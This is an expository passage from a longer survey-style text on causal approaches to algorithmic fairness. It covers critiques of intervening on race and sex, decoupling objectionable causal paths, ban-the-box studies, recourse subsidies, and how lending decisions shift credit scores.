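Graphs of the first two kinds both describe the present world, and in practice they overlap. The data would fit the basketball chain equally well with every arrow reversed, because in either case sex gives no further information about position once height is known. We can rule out the reversed chain only because we already know that height does not cause sex.

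As in the lending case, a graph of the present world doesn't show which of its arrows are unjust. Tang and colleagues suggest that people might accept the path from sex through height to position but object to a path of the same shape from nationality through favourite colour to reckless driving.

Confusing the ideal reading with the others causes errors. Suppose an analyst decides that height should not influence a player's position, so the ideal graph has no arrow from height to position. If the analyst then uses this graph to audit the real league, the audit leaves out the influence the analyst objected to. The graph implies that sex has no effect on points, because the only path from sex to points ran through the missing arrow, but in the records men still outscore women by 30 points a season.

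The opposite mistake is to predict the ideal world with equations fitted to the present world. The analyst needs a new rule for assigning positions to find out how many points women would score if height did not matter, because the fitted equation still assigns positions by height. The scoring equation may also need to change, since a short player near the basket might not score 500.

An audit can be wrong about both the variable and the world. One audit in the survey starts with a graph of an imagined fair world in which height and position both affect points. The auditor then replaces points with Ŷ and applies the graph to a regression without knowing how the regression works, so the graph describes neither the real league nor the regression.

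Nabi and Shpitser describe a "fair world", and Leininger and colleagues describe a fictitious world. Both avoid this confusion by stating which effects they have removed.

### The argument that nobody can change only race or sex

Even an accurate graph of the present world may contain a node that nobody can change on its own. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, make this objection to causal graphs that contain race or sex. Their argument has four steps:

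1. A causal graph can separate the effects of an attribute only if it is modular, meaning that each mechanism could change while the others stayed the same.
2. Race and sex consist partly of the social relations that these graphs show as their effects.
3. Changing one of those relations therefore changes what race or sex is, and with it the way race or sex brings about everything else.
4. So an instruction such as "change the applicant's sex but hold department choice fixed" doesn't describe a well-defined intervention.

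The first step follows from how analysts calculate direct effects. In the Berkeley case, one equation makes department choice depend on sex, and another makes admission depend on sex and department. To find the direct effect of sex in the maths department, the analyst imagines that everyone applies to maths, then compares admissions when every form is marked "male" with admissions when every form is marked "female". This works only if the admission equation stays the same when the analyst overrides the equation for department choice.

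The second step relies on the difference between causing something and being part of what it is. Throwing a rock at a window can cause it to break, and the throw comes before the break. Two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom don't cause a water molecule in this way, because they make it up at every moment it exists. Removing one of the hydrogen atoms leaves a different substance with different properties.

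Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think social categories resemble the molecule, and they start with religion, where this is easier to see. A graph might have arrows from "Catholic" to attending Sunday Mass and to believing that the pope is infallible. Individual Catholics can skip Mass, but suppose all Catholics gave it up and went to a synagogue on Saturdays instead. If the graph were modular, "Catholic" would still mean what it means today and have all its other effects. They find this absurd because practices such as the Mass are part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is.

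They say the same about sex. More men than women apply to study maths, and people associate maths with men. They argue that such patterns are part of what it means to be a man or a woman in our society, so if women applied to maths as often as men, being a woman would mean something else. Knowing how a committee would treat women in that world would therefore not settle whether Berkeley actually discriminates.

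Hu and Kohler-Hausmann use an example about earlobes to argue that sex is more than a bodily trait. An admissions officer rejects applicants with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and perhaps unkind, but it isn't discrimination in the sense that worries people about race and sex, because attached earlobes have no social meaning. If society steered people with attached earlobes away from maths and treated them as unsuited to it, the same rejection would be serious. They conclude that the moral importance of sex discrimination depends on the social relations that a modular graph removes from sex.

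Hu and Kohler-Hausmann do not fully defend the view that society constructs race and sex, and someone who identifies race with appearance and ancestry can reject the second step of their argument. The earlobe example shows that social relations make discrimination on the basis of a trait morally important, but it doesn't show that these relations are part of the trait, since a trait could also matter because of what it causes. They also don't explain how to decide which relations are constitutive. Department choice may be part of what sex is, but it's less clear that a credit score of 600 is part of what race is.

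If the argument succeeds, it counts most strongly against path-specific methods, because they change the protected attribute A along some arrows but not others. It would also count against counterfactual fairness, which depends on what Ruth's score would have been in the other group. It would not affect demographic parity, which involves no intervention on A.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want to keep modelling, and they propose diagrams that show which practices and beliefs make up a category. Researchers could use these diagrams to ask how the category's meaning would change if those practices or beliefs changed. They would still need a moral theory to determine which ways of acting on the category are wrong.

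### Treating perceived race as the cause

One reply is to replace the applicant's race with the employer's belief about it, since an employer reading a résumé reacts to that belief and an experimenter can change it. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) traces this proposal to a 2011 paper by Greiner and Rubin. In the best-known résumé experiment, by Bertrand and Mullainathan, résumés with white-sounding names got 50 per cent more invitations to interview than those with Black-sounding names, and benefited more from better qualifications.

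This preserves the causal interpretation of such experiments without requiring anyone to imagine an applicant with a different race, but it narrows the question. If the cause is what a lender believes when the file arrives, everything that shaped the file earlier, such as schooling and wages, is held fixed. The analyst can then ask whether the lender treats two identical files differently, but not whether race lowered Ruth's score, which is the effect counterfactual fairness is meant to correct.

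Mossé and colleagues doubt that the reply works even for the narrow question. If names and universities are part of what race is, then perceiving someone's race is bound up with perceiving their name and university, and the original problem arises again for perceived race. They also cite Weinberger's worry that harming someone because of a mistaken belief about their race may not be the same wrong as harming them because of their race.

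Weinberger proposed in 2022 that experimenters manipulate signals of race, such as names, which are effects of race and not part of it. Mossé and colleagues reply that he would have to classify every awkward feature as a signal, including schooling and social class. That would leave little of race except appearance and ancestry, which amounts to denying the second step of the argument. They add that a name can change how employers interpret the rest of a résumé, so its effect is hard to isolate. Neither reply therefore answers someone who accepts the second step.

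### Describing race at two levels

Mossé and colleagues accept the second step but deny that it rules out causal models. They point out that both sides assume all the variables belong in one graph. Mossé and colleagues instead use two graphs.

In their example, an experimenter has trained a bird to peck at anything red. The bird pecks at a crimson object because it is crimson, and also because it is red. Nobody can turn the object from red to blue without changing its shade, so a graph that contains both colour and shade is not modular. But two separate graphs, one with an arrow from shade to pecking and the other with an arrow from colour to pecking, are each modular.

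A function called an alignment maps shades to colours, so crimson and scarlet become red, and cyan and turquoise become blue. The alignment is causally consistent if changing the shade and then translating the result into a colour always gives the same result as translating first and then changing the colour.

Race takes the place of colour, and features such as appearance, ancestry, name and schooling take the place of shades. To intervene on race is to change these features so that the person would count as a member of another race. For two résumés that differ only in the name, the experimenters' claim becomes

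P(callback | do(race₁)) − P(callback | do(race₂)) = P(callback | do(résumé₁)) − P(callback | do(résumé₂))

The experiment measures the right-hand side. This equals the left-hand side, the effect of race, if the alignments linking race and résumés to a person's full set of features are causally consistent.

This reply preserves the ordinary claim that race itself causes worse treatment, even if race consists partly of social relations. It also allows the question that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann prefer. Suppose a girl called Oona is not allowed to watch *Game of Thrones* because she is a child. We can ask whether she would be allowed to if she were an adult, which changes her features, or if society had a different idea of childhood, which changes the alignment. Mossé and colleagues regard both as causal questions.

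They concede that the consistency requirement may fail. Changing "Greg" to "Jamal" on a résumé may affect callbacks by a different amount than changing Harvard to Howard, a historically Black university. If so, the effect of race has no single size until someone decides how to combine such changes. They say it is an open question whether any plausible alignment is even roughly consistent across different settings. The alignment can also shift. If experimenters flooded a city with applications from people called Jamal, recruiters might come to associate the name with race more or less strongly. Researchers can ignore this possibility in a small experiment, but it may matter for a large policy.

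They also accept that choosing the right comparison is partly a moral matter. In the 2020 US Supreme Court case *Bostock*, an employer had fired a man for being gay. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept, and found sex discrimination. The dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired. Both sides changed his sex but disagreed about what else to change.

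The two-level model also creates a problem for methods that remove unwanted effects. If schooling is part of race, the two are in different graphs, and neither graph contains a direct effect of race with schooling held fixed. An analyst can still hold schooling fixed and change the name, but that gives the effect of the name rather than of race. The model therefore preserves the total effect of race better than it preserves the division into direct and indirect effects that Nabi and Shpitser's method depends on.

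### Keeping race fixed

In *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024) avoid the disputed intervention by leaving every equation in the model unchanged and asking what different background factors would have led to a different result for the same person. Philosophers and computer scientists call this a backtracking counterfactual.

In their simplest example, an employer hires everyone from the majority group, but hires minority applicants only if their qualification score is above zero. Scores have the same bell-shaped distribution around zero in both groups. If a rejected minority applicant had instead been offered the job, while staying in her group, her score would have to have been above zero, whereas a majority applicant could have any score and still get an offer. This difference shows that the employer discriminates,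 without requiring us to imagine anyone changing groups.

To make this a criterion, the analyst lists the features that represent a person's opportunity to get a result, S. Stars mark counterfactual values. A predictor gives an individual equal opportunity if, for every result y*,

P(S* | Ŷ* = y*, Ŷ = y, X = x, A = a) = P(S* | Ŷ* = y*)

The left side describes the opportunities with which this person could have obtained the result, and the right side describes those of the whole population. The analyst must also say which background factors a person could have changed and by how much.

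Bynum and colleagues tested the criterion on simulated job applicants, with age as the protected attribute. Every model that used only changeable features satisfied it when qualifications were balanced across age groups, but none did when circumstances related to age also affected one of the qualifications. Even a random predictor fails in that case, because choosing people at random does not correct the imbalance in their qualifications. On the law school data from Kusner and colleagues, a random predictor, a predictor that satisfied counterfactual fairness and two ordinary predictors also failed once the list of opportunities included the entrance exam score.

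This method can compare individuals without requiring modularity or imagining Ruth in another group. But it requires a causal model, so the conditions about the right variable and the right world still apply. It also moves the moral judgement to the choice of which opportunities to list. An analyst who considers the imbalance in exam scores acceptable can take the exam off the list, and a predictor may then pass.

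The criterion often can't serve as a constraint on predictions, since no predictor satisfies it when qualifications are unbalanced. Bynum and colleagues conclude that someone would have to change the process that produced the imbalance. A rejected applicant also can't use the method to learn whether she would have got in if she had been white, because it replaces that question with a different one.

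### Neutralising only the objectionable arrows

A different complaint about causal constraints is that they alter parts of the process that nobody objects to. Tang, Wang and colleagues call this "disguised procedural unfairness" and propose a way to avoid it in *Procedural Fairness Through Decoupling Objectionable Data Generating Components* (2023).

In an invented example, income rises by $1,000 for every year of age and by $2,000 for every year of marriage, and people gain on average half a year of marriage for every year of age. An analyst considers the influence of marriage on income unfair and excludes marriage from the model. The best-fitting model then raises the forecast by $1,000 + 0.5 × $2,000 = $2,000 for every year of age. Excluding marriage has therefore doubled the effect of age in the model, although nobody thought the original effect was unfair.

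Tang and colleagues found such distortions in a linear model with five variables. When they fitted it under the constraints proposed by Kilbertus and colleagues and by Nabi and Shpitser, a coefficient that should have stayed the same took several different values. They see no reason to prefer any of these values over the others. This violates a requirement they take from the philosopher John Rawls: people with the same talents and the same willingness to use them should have the same prospects, regardless of arbitrary contingencies.

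Their method leaves the fitted equations alone and changes what goes into them:

1. The analyst marks the objectionable arrows. These can start anywhere in the graph. It isn't unjust that men are taller on average, but an employer's preference for tall people may be, so the objectionable arrow runs from height to hiring.
2. The analyst fits an equation for each variable to the real data, without any fairness constraint.
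3. To make a forecast, the analyst works through the graph from causes to effects. Each objectionable arrow carries a fixed reference value in place of the person's own value. Other arrows carry the recorded value, or a recomputed one if a reference value has changed something upstream.
4. A search finds the reference values that give the least advantaged group the highest average forecast. This follows Rawls's difference principle, by which inequalities should benefit the worst-off most.

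In the income example, the model keeps both coefficients but treats everyone as having been married for, say, ten years. Each year of age still adds $1,000 to the forecast, but the actual length of a person's marriage no longer affects it.

The main experiment uses the Adult data, with 32,561 people for training and 16,281 for testing. A forecast of more than $50,000 a year counts as an approval, and women are the least advantaged group. The table shows the percentage-point change in approval rates compared with an unconstrained model. Each row adds an objectionable arrow to those above it.

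| Arrow added | Reference values for all arrows so far | Women earning less | Women earning more | Men earning less | Men earning more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex → income | male | +0.6 | +2.9 | +0.1 | 0 |
| Marital status → income | female, married | +38.7 | +44.9 | +32.3 | +26.9 |
| Marital status → work | female, married, married | +39.1 | +44.2 | +32.8 | +27.1 |
| Marital status → education | male, married, married, single | +48.3 | +42.6 | +46.3 | +29.8 |

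By comparison, Chiappa and Gillam's path-specific correction lowered approval rates, including the already very low rate for women who earn less than $50,000. Tang and colleagues also note that the best reference value for sex in the second row is "female". The model helps women most by treating everyone as a married woman in the income equation, rather than by treating women as men.

Most of the gains came from treating everyone as married, while treating women as men in the income equation changed little. Women with high incomes gained 18 points more than men with high incomes, so the gap between them narrowed. But approving someone whose recorded income is below $50,000 counts as an error, and these errors rose by 32 to 48 points once the model treated everyone as married. If lenders used these forecasts to approve loans, many of the new borrowers might be unable to repay.

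The search for favourable reference values is partly responsible. In the linear income example, the search would assign everyone the longest marriage in the permitted range. This raises every forecast by the same amount and leaves the ranking of applicants unchanged, so a university with a fixed number of places would admit the same people whatever the reference value.

Another experiment, on public health coverage, used the same graph and the same objectionable arrows for three US states. The best reference value for sex in the income equation was "male" in California and New York but "female" in Florida. The reference values are therefore whichever inputs produce the most favourable forecasts for the chosen group, and they do not describe a fair mechanism.

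### Whether decoupling meets the three conditions

Decoupling avoids the mismatch between Y and Ŷ because the analyst computes the forecast from the equations of the outcome's graph. The two therefore have the same arrows, except for the changed inputs. The basketball team could have made the chain correct for its forecast this way, but the analyst still has to specify the outcome's chain correctly.

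The status of the graph is also clear at the start, since the equations describe the present world and the analyst marks the arrows that carry artificial values. The status of the final forecast is less clear. It no longer describes the present world, but because the reference values come from a search for high forecasts, it does not clearly describe a world without discrimination either. The method also needs someone to say which arrows are objectionable, and Tang and colleagues admit that it may not be effective without such guidance.

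Tang and colleagues state that their framework relies on modularity, and that modularity may fail in dynamic settings and in systems with feedback loops, where their method does not directly apply. In a static setting, a computer can always do the calculation, because it can put "female" into one equation and "male" into another. But the claim that the untouched arrows are neutral depends on modularity. At Berkeley, an analyst might mark the arrow from sex to admission as objectionable and leave the arrow from department to admission alone. If Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right that the association of maths with men is part of what sex is, a rule that treats applicants to maths differently already acts on sex, and the analyst has left part of the objectionable process in place.

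## Why changing a model does not change a social system

An analyst who marks every objectionable arrow correctly still corrects only a forecast. In their survey, Tang and colleagues treat this as a basic limit of working against the data generating process. Written out in steps, their argument is:

1. A causal fairness constraint acts on a prediction.
2. The discrimination at issue lies in how outcomes arise, for example in why some people default.
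3. The decision-maker does not control that process.
4. Social change is gradual and happens at the level of institutions, above any single lending model.
5. So deleting an arrow from a causal graph, or intervening once and for all, does not remove the discrimination.

For example, the university whose test lowers one group's scores by 10 points can add 10 points to its forecast for each applicant in that group, but next year's test will lower the group's scores again. The university has to repeat the correction every year, and if it stops, its forecasts will again be too low for that group.

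Decision-makers have some influence over the data generating process, so the claim about control is too strong if it means they have none. In the lending graph, a loan changes next year's score, so a lender alters the population a little, and a very large lender may alter it a lot. Tang and colleagues say only that the process is "not always" within a decision-maker's control. The claim about gradual change also needs qualifying, because a legislature can change a rule overnight even if the effects take decades. A lender's lack of control is enough to show that its constraint leaves the discrimination in place. The slow pace of change matters more for a government, which controls schools and might hope to fix them with a single reform.

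### Opportunity hoarding

Tang and colleagues give opportunity hoarding as their example of a system-level cause. The term comes from the sociologist Charles Tilly, who used it in *Durable Inequality* (1998) for cases where a network of people, bounded by a category such as family, ethnicity or religion, acquires a valuable resource and keeps it among its members. The resource must be renewable and possible to monopolise, such as a trade with a steady supply of jobs. Tilly's example was a group of immigrants from the Italian town of Roccasecca who settled in Mamaroneck, New York, and passed landscape gardening work to relatives and others from their hometown.

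People in such a network can hoard opportunities without disliking outsiders. Tilly distinguished hoarding from exploitation, in which powerful people profit from the labour of others and deny them its full value. A gardener who hires his cousin exploits no one, but if enough trades hire this way, a group whose members started out in few of those trades will stay poor.

Suppose a woman earns less because she is outside the network, and she falls behind on a loan. A bank can remove the effect of her group from its forecast, but it can't get her into the gardening trade. An auditor may not find a discriminatory decision to correct, because the gardener never advertised the job and so no dataset contains a rejected application from her.

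### Which claims the argument defeats

One could reply that nobody thinks a fair predictor repairs society. Kusner and colleagues made the same point when they limited their method to what institutions can influence. The control argument does not work against that modest claim, because a bank does control its own forecasts.

The argument shows that correcting a forecast does not by itself remove bias from the data. Tang and colleagues point out that fixing a prediction at one moment does not guarantee unbiased records later, and in some dynamic studies the data get worse. The argument also shows that removing an effect from a model does not mean people would now do as well as if that effect were absent from their lives.

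A more ambitious claim is that reform would result if many institutions each corrected their own model. Tang and colleagues consider a group that finds it harder than others to overturn a refusal in both lending and school admissions. They take this as a sign of a wider disadvantage, and suggest that investing in the group's schools may compensate for it better than separate adjustments by each bank and school. That is plausible, since better schooling would help with both loans and admissions, but comparing these policies requires evidence. The control argument alone can't show that the separate adjustments achieve nothing.

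### People affect their neighbours

A correct graph of individuals can also be a poor guide to changing a society for technical reasons. One is that people and the places they live in affect each other. *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (Tang, London and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of income. A neighbourhood's prosperity affects what its residents earn, and their earnings determine how prosperous it is. Raising one person's income therefore affects the neighbours. This violates the "no interference" assumption, used in most causal analysis, that what happens to one person does not change other people's outcomes.

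Some made-up numbers show how much this can matter. In a neighbourhood of 100 people, let each person's income be

income = 0.5 × (average income in the neighbourhood) + personal factors

If a grant raises one resident's personal factors by $10,000, the average rises by $200 and everyone gains $100 from that rise. The recipient gains $10,100 in total, and the other 99 residents gain $9,900 between them. An analyst who studies only the recipient sees about half of the total effect. If all 100 residents get the grant, each gains $20,000, nearly twice what the analyst would predict from the single recipient.

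Counterfactual fairness moves Ruth to the other group while everyone around her stays the same. Doing this separately for each person doesn't describe a society in which the groups had equal standing, because in that society the people around her would be different too.

Giving each year its own variables, as in the lending graph, can remove the loop, but the arrows between people remain, so the analyst still needs a model of the whole neighbourhood. For the same fairness problem, *A Systems Thinking Approach to Algorithmic Fairness* (Lam, 2025) therefore uses both a causal graph without loops to identify discrimination and a feedback diagram to explain why differences between groups persist.

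### A static graph leaves out the path

The other technical reason concerns time. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (Beretta, 2026) proposes that a static structural causal model is a compressed description of a process in time, which keeps the equilibrium the process eventually reaches and discards the path to it. For certain linear processes that reach equilibrium, the paper gives a method for deriving the static model from the dynamic one while preserving the effects of interventions. For social systems in general, the proposal remains a hypothesis.

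The ideal gas law, pV = nRT, is an example. If someone heats a gas in a sealed container of fixed volume, the law gives the pressure once the gas has settled. It doesn't describe how long this takes or what the molecules do in the meantime.

Hardly anyone cares how a gas reaches equilibrium, but people do care how a population gets there. Beretta imagines a government that permanently fixes the number of births per year. After about 110 years the age structure would stop changing, and in Beretta's simplified version every age group would be equally large. A static model could predict that end state, but the government would be more interested in the decades before it, when the number of workers and the burden on pensions would rise and fall. Later governments would probably change the policy before the population ever settled. Some systems never settle, such as predator and prey populations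 that rise and fall in cycles, and a model that keeps only the equilibrium then omits the behaviour that matters.

Here is how the problem looks in lending, again with invented figures. Suppose the gap between two groups' average credit scores carries over from year to year at 95 per cent, and discrimination in jobs and housing adds 3 points annually:

next year's gap = 0.95 × this year's gap + 3

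The gap settles at 60 points, because 5 per cent of 60 is 3. A static graph fitted to the records has an arrow from group to score worth 60 points. Deleting the arrow makes the gap zero, but this deletion could stand for two quite different policies:

| Policy | Gap after 10 years | Gap after 20 years | Where it settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the discrimination for good | 36 | 22 | 0 |
| Close the gap once and leave the discrimination | 24 | 38 | 60 |

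The one-off correction looks better for the first ten years, but then its effect fades. *Tier Balancing* gives a similar formal result for a model of repeated lending.

Even the dynamic equation assumes that 0.95 and 3 stay fixed whatever anybody does. Beretta calls this condition autonomy and identifies it with modularity. The condition may fail because the model leaves out something that influences the mechanisms. If employers react to a new policy, for instance, the analyst will see a change in an equation that was supposed to stay constant.

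### Auditing places as well as people

If much of the disadvantage comes from places and institutions, an audit of race and sex alone will miss some of it. Tang and colleagues therefore want researchers to measure social determinants, meaning conditions of a shared context that social forces have shaped. School funding in a postal district is a social determinant, but the postal code itself is only a label. They write that "one cannot improve a zip code", but one can improve the schools or the air in it. They also require that the context's boundaries not depend on the characteristics of the people inside them. If officials once drew a district's boundary by race, its racial make-up is therefore a proxy for race and does not count as a social determinant.

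They support the proposal with a model of college admissions. Applicants live in a rich or a poor region, and the minority group is relatively concentrated in the poor one. Within a region, race makes no difference to how well prepared people are. A selective college reserves a quota of places for minority applicants. The theorem concerns two people: a majority applicant from the poor region and a minority applicant from the rich one. The quota sets a higher bar for the first than for the second unless, at some score, applicants from the rich region reach that score often enough compared with applicants from the poor region. "Often enough" means at least

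η / (1 + (1 − η) × minority applicants / majority applicants)

times as often, where η is the size of the quota relative to the minority's share of all applicants.

This expression is the minority's admission rate divided by the majority's. With 200 minority applicants, 800 majority applicants, 100 places and η = 1.5, the quota is 30 places. The college admits 15 per cent of the minority and 8.75 per cent of the majority, a ratio of 1.71. The poor majority applicant faces the higher bar unless there is some score that people from the rich region are at least 1.71 times as likely to reach.

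Tang and colleagues point out that this harm is easier to avoid when the regions are more unequal, and becomes likelier as conditions improve. This odd result makes sense if the college admits the same share of each group from both regions. When the regions differ greatly, the bar is then much lower in the poor region than in the rich one, which can outweigh the effect of the quota. If the college instead used a single cut-off for each group, any quota above the minority's natural share would set the higher bar for majority applicants, however unequal the regions were. The result therefore depends on how the college distributes places between regions. The broader point, that a quota by race gives nothing to a poor majority applicant who went to the same bad schools, holds either way. But the model, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge, leaves out racial discrimination within a region or a school.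 This omission favours remedies based on place.

Their census study shows how much people of the same race and sex can differ. It combines 2023 data for California areas of at least 100,000 residents with an index that ranks places by deprivation. The median annual income of African American women was $38,000 in the least deprived areas, $23,800 in the middle ones and $18,800 in the most deprived. An audit that puts all these women in one group would miss the differences. The figures don't measure how much of the gap the areas cause, since women who earn more can afford to live in better-off places.

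The third study covers about 54,000 breast cancer screenings of around 45,000 patients at OSF HealthCare, a US hospital system, from 2012 to 2022. White women in the most deprived quarter of the index had their first screening later than those in the least deprived quarter, by over three years on average and nearly five at the median. All the hospitals used the same guideline, so different official advice can't explain the delay, but transport and access to clinics might.

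Tang and colleagues then simulated what would happen if women in the poor region were first screened at the ages usual in the rich one. With 10,000 screenings, the number done at or before the onset of cancer rose from 1,367 to 1,461, about 7 per cent. The simulation drew the onset of cancer from national rates and assumed that women are screened regularly after their first appointment. The simulation does not show which barrier to remove, and Tang and colleagues make no causal claim about the barriers.

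One objection is that existing methods could handle a social determinant as just another protected attribute. Tang and colleagues reply that those methods still define unfairness by group and adjust for differences between places as a nuisance instead of investigating them. Their reply is more about aims than mathematics, since the "social determinant parity" they suggest compares predictions across levels of deprivation much as demographic parity compares them across groups.

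Another objection is that the causal effect of race already includes the effect of neighbourhoods. They have a better answer to this one, which is that changing a person's race in a model is a different intervention from improving a school, and a government can do only the second. They also say that an individual's race does not cause the local environment. That is true of air quality, but race has affected who lives where, as their own account of redlining shows, so part of a neighbourhood's effect on a person can still be an effect of race.

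### Hiding criminal records from employers

US law provides a test of these ideas outside machine learning. Many job application forms have a box for applicants to tick if they have a criminal conviction. "Ban the box" laws remove the box and postpone background checks until later in hiring. *Criminal Justice and Employment Discrimination* (Granik and Kulow, 2026) reports that 37 states and over 150 cities and counties have adopted such laws or broader versions of them. Supporters hoped the laws would also help Black men, who are more likely to have a record. On a causal graph, the reform looks like deleting the arrow from criminal record to the employer's first decision.

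To test how employers responded to ban-the-box laws, Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after the laws took effect there in 2015. Each pair of applications had one distinctly Black name and one distinctly white name, and the researchers randomly gave some applicants a felony conviction. Many employers had never asked about criminal records, so the researchers could compare the change in the racial gap at companies that had to drop the question with the change at companies the law didn't affect.

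Employers that asked about criminal records were 63 per cent more likely to call back applicants without a record than applicants with one. These employers called white applicants 7 per cent more often than similar Black applicants before the ban on such questions, and 43 per cent more often after it.

The likely explanation is statistical discrimination, in which an employer who lacks information about a person relies on beliefs about the person's group. Agan and Starr (2016), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination*, an earlier version of the study, cite an estimate that 25 per cent of the Black population and 6 per cent of the rest have a felony conviction. When an application includes the box, the employer can see whether the applicant reports a conviction. Without the box, an employer who guesses from race will treat every Black applicant as having a 25 per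 cent chance of a felony conviction and every white applicant as having roughly a 6 per cent chance. This hurts Black men without a record and helps white men with one, and the data gave some support to both effects. Agan and Starr think employers' guesses exaggerated the real difference in conviction rates.

After the ban, a criminal record no longer had a direct effect on callbacks, but the direct effect of race was stronger. An analyst who had estimated the employers' equation before the ban and assumed that only the effect of a record would change would have predicted a smaller racial gap in callbacks.

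It is much less certain whether the laws also reduced employment. Doleac and Hansen, in *Does "Ban the Box" Help or Hurt Low-Skilled Workers?*, found that the laws reduced it by 3.4 percentage points for young Black men with little education and 2.3 points for Hispanic men. Burton and Wasser (2025), in *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, corrected errors in how that study had coded the laws. The estimates from one national survey stayed similar, but in another survey with a much larger sample, there was no longer a detectable effect.

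In *Ban-the-Box Laws*, Kaestner and Wang (2024) extended the analysis to 2019, when many more of the laws covered private employers. They estimated that young Black men's employment fell by three to four percentage points up to 2014 and rose by two points after that, with no statistically significant effect over the whole period. Most of the estimated early fall came from laws that applied only to state jobs, which seems implausible because so few people hold those jobs. Kaestner and Wang suspect that the laws did little because they are hard to enforce, and cite a survey of businesses around Minneapolis in which 21 per cent still asked about criminal records on their forms in 2016, despite the law.

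Some studies found benefits. Shoag and Veuger (2016), in *Banning the Box*, estimated that employment rose by up to 4 per cent among residents of the neighbourhoods with the most crime. They also reweighted Agan and Starr's results to account for how many Black men have a record, and calculated that the overall callback rate for Black applicants hardly changed, from 9.9 to 9.8 per cent. If so, the ban mainly moved opportunities from Black men without a record to Black men with one. But they used arrest rates in place of conviction rates, which probably overstates how many gained, since far more people have been arrested than convicted of a felony. The Collateral Consequences Resource Center's *New national study finds ban-the-box policies generally effective* reports that the economist Terry-Ann Craigie found better prospects in public employment for people with records, and no sign of racial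 stereotyping there.

Shoag and Veuger also found that after a ban, employers asked for more experience and education in their job advertisements. They had lost one signal of what they considered a good worker and looked for others. Black men gained on balance in this study, while Black women, who rarely have convictions, did worse.

These results can coexist because the experiment measured callbacks at particular companies, and a callback does not always lead to a job. *Ban The Box?* (Patty and Penn, 2022) uses a theoretical model to show that hiding a record can help both employer and applicant, harm both, or help either at the other's expense, depending on the labour market. In the model, applicants may change how much they invest in their skills once an employer can no longer see the record. Granik and Kulow conclude that the evidence of ineffectiveness is inconclusive and no reason to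 abandon the laws. That seems fair about employment, but the wider gap in callbacks still needs to be addressed.

The ban resembles leaving a variable out of a regression, which then puts more weight on whatever correlates with that variable. A lender that imposes counterfactual fairness on its own forecast prevents this substitution within the forecast, to the extent that its causal model is right. But a loan officer who reads the forecast and distrusts it could still make the substitution, as could employers and landlords who use their own methods. Agan and Starr suggest combining the ban with better enforcement of discrimination law, or with tax credits that make employers more willing to hire people with records. Either combination would address the reasons behind employers' guesses as well as the information they see.

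### When to change the circumstances instead of the classifier

In some cases, no reasonable change to the model will fix the unfairness. Von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues argue in *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* that recourse (what a rejected person would have to change to get a different decision) can be unfair even when the predictions are fair.

In one example, a bank gives a credit card to everyone with an above-average income. Two groups have the same average income, but incomes in one are twice as spread out. Each person has a background factor U, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and their income relative to the average is 2U in the wider group and U in the narrower one. The bank approves half of each group. Its decisions also satisfy counterfactual fairness, because switching groups would double or halve a person's distance from the average but never move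 them across it. Yet rejected people in the wider group are on average 1.6 units of income below the cutoff, twice the 0.8 in the narrower group.

The bank could make recourse equal for every individual only by approving everyone or no one. It could match the groups' average recourse by using separate cut-offs, but under these equations it would have to approve about 96 per cent of the wider group and 50 per cent of the other.

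Von Kügelgen and colleagues instead propose a subsidy of 1.5 units for everyone in the wider group who is more than 1.5 units below the average, about 23 per cent of that group. Nobody crosses the bank's cut-off, so its decisions stay the same. The average shortfall in the wider group drops from 1.6 to about 0.9, close to the other group's 0.8. Among subsidies of this form, which raise people just below a chosen income to the cut-off, this one narrows the difference most and costs the most. A smaller budget could fund larger payments to fewer people or smaller payments to more people.

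Their case for such a societal intervention is strongest when, as here, the difference lies in people's circumstances and the bank's rule is accurate. Constraining the classifier puts the cost on the bank, which has to give cards to people it would otherwise refuse, while the cost of a subsidy falls on whoever funds it. They suggest comparing policies by their cost and by how much they reduce the difference in recourse. Who ought to bear the cost is a separate moral question.

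The comparison needs a believable measure of effort, which is hard to get. In their study of the Adult data, the recourse rated as least effort for one older woman from outside the US was to work 92 hours a week, with an effort score of 67. Had she been an American man of the same age, it would have been to get a professional degree and a private-sector job, with a score of 5.5. Few people would find the second option twelve times easier than the first. The scores come from numerical distances between values in the dataset, so they depend partly on how it codes hours and education.

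The subsidy is also a one-off correction. It raises some people's incomes but does not change whatever makes incomes in that group twice as spread out, so the government has to pay it again to the next set of applicants. The forecast of its effect also assumes that wages and rents stay the same. If employers pay recipients less, or landlords charge them more, recipients will lose part of the benefit.

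## How one round of decisions can help or harm a group

Every loan a bank makes raises or lowers the borrower's credit score. Liu and colleagues calculated how one round of loans changes a group's average score. They found that a fairness criterion meant to protect a group can raise its average, leave it unchanged or lower it, depending on how many loans the criterion requires the bank to make.

### Two break-even points

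Let ρ(x) be the probability that a person with credit score x repays. If repaying adds 75 points and defaulting costs 150, a loan changes the person's score on average by

Δ(x) = 75ρ(x) − 150(1 − ρ(x)) = 225ρ(x) − 150

This is positive only if ρ(x) is above 2/3. The bank does its own sum. If it earns 1 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses 4 on a default, its expected profit is

u(x) = ρ(x) − 4(1 − ρ(x)) = 5ρ(x) − 4

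which is positive only if ρ(x) is above 0.8.

People between the two figures would gain from a loan on average, but the bank refuses them because it would lose money. An applicant with a repayment probability of 0.75 would gain 18.75 points on average, though a quarter of such borrowers would default and lose 150. People below 2/3, such as Ruth, who had an even chance of repaying, would on average lose points and lose the bank money, so a refusal avoids an expected loss for both sides.

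Liu and colleagues assume throughout their theory that the bank's break-even point is higher than the borrower's, because a bank loses the sum it lent when a borrower defaults but earns only the interest when the borrower repays. A bank that only maximises profit therefore never lowers a group's average score, since everyone it accepts is above the borrower's break-even point of 2/3.

### The outcome curve

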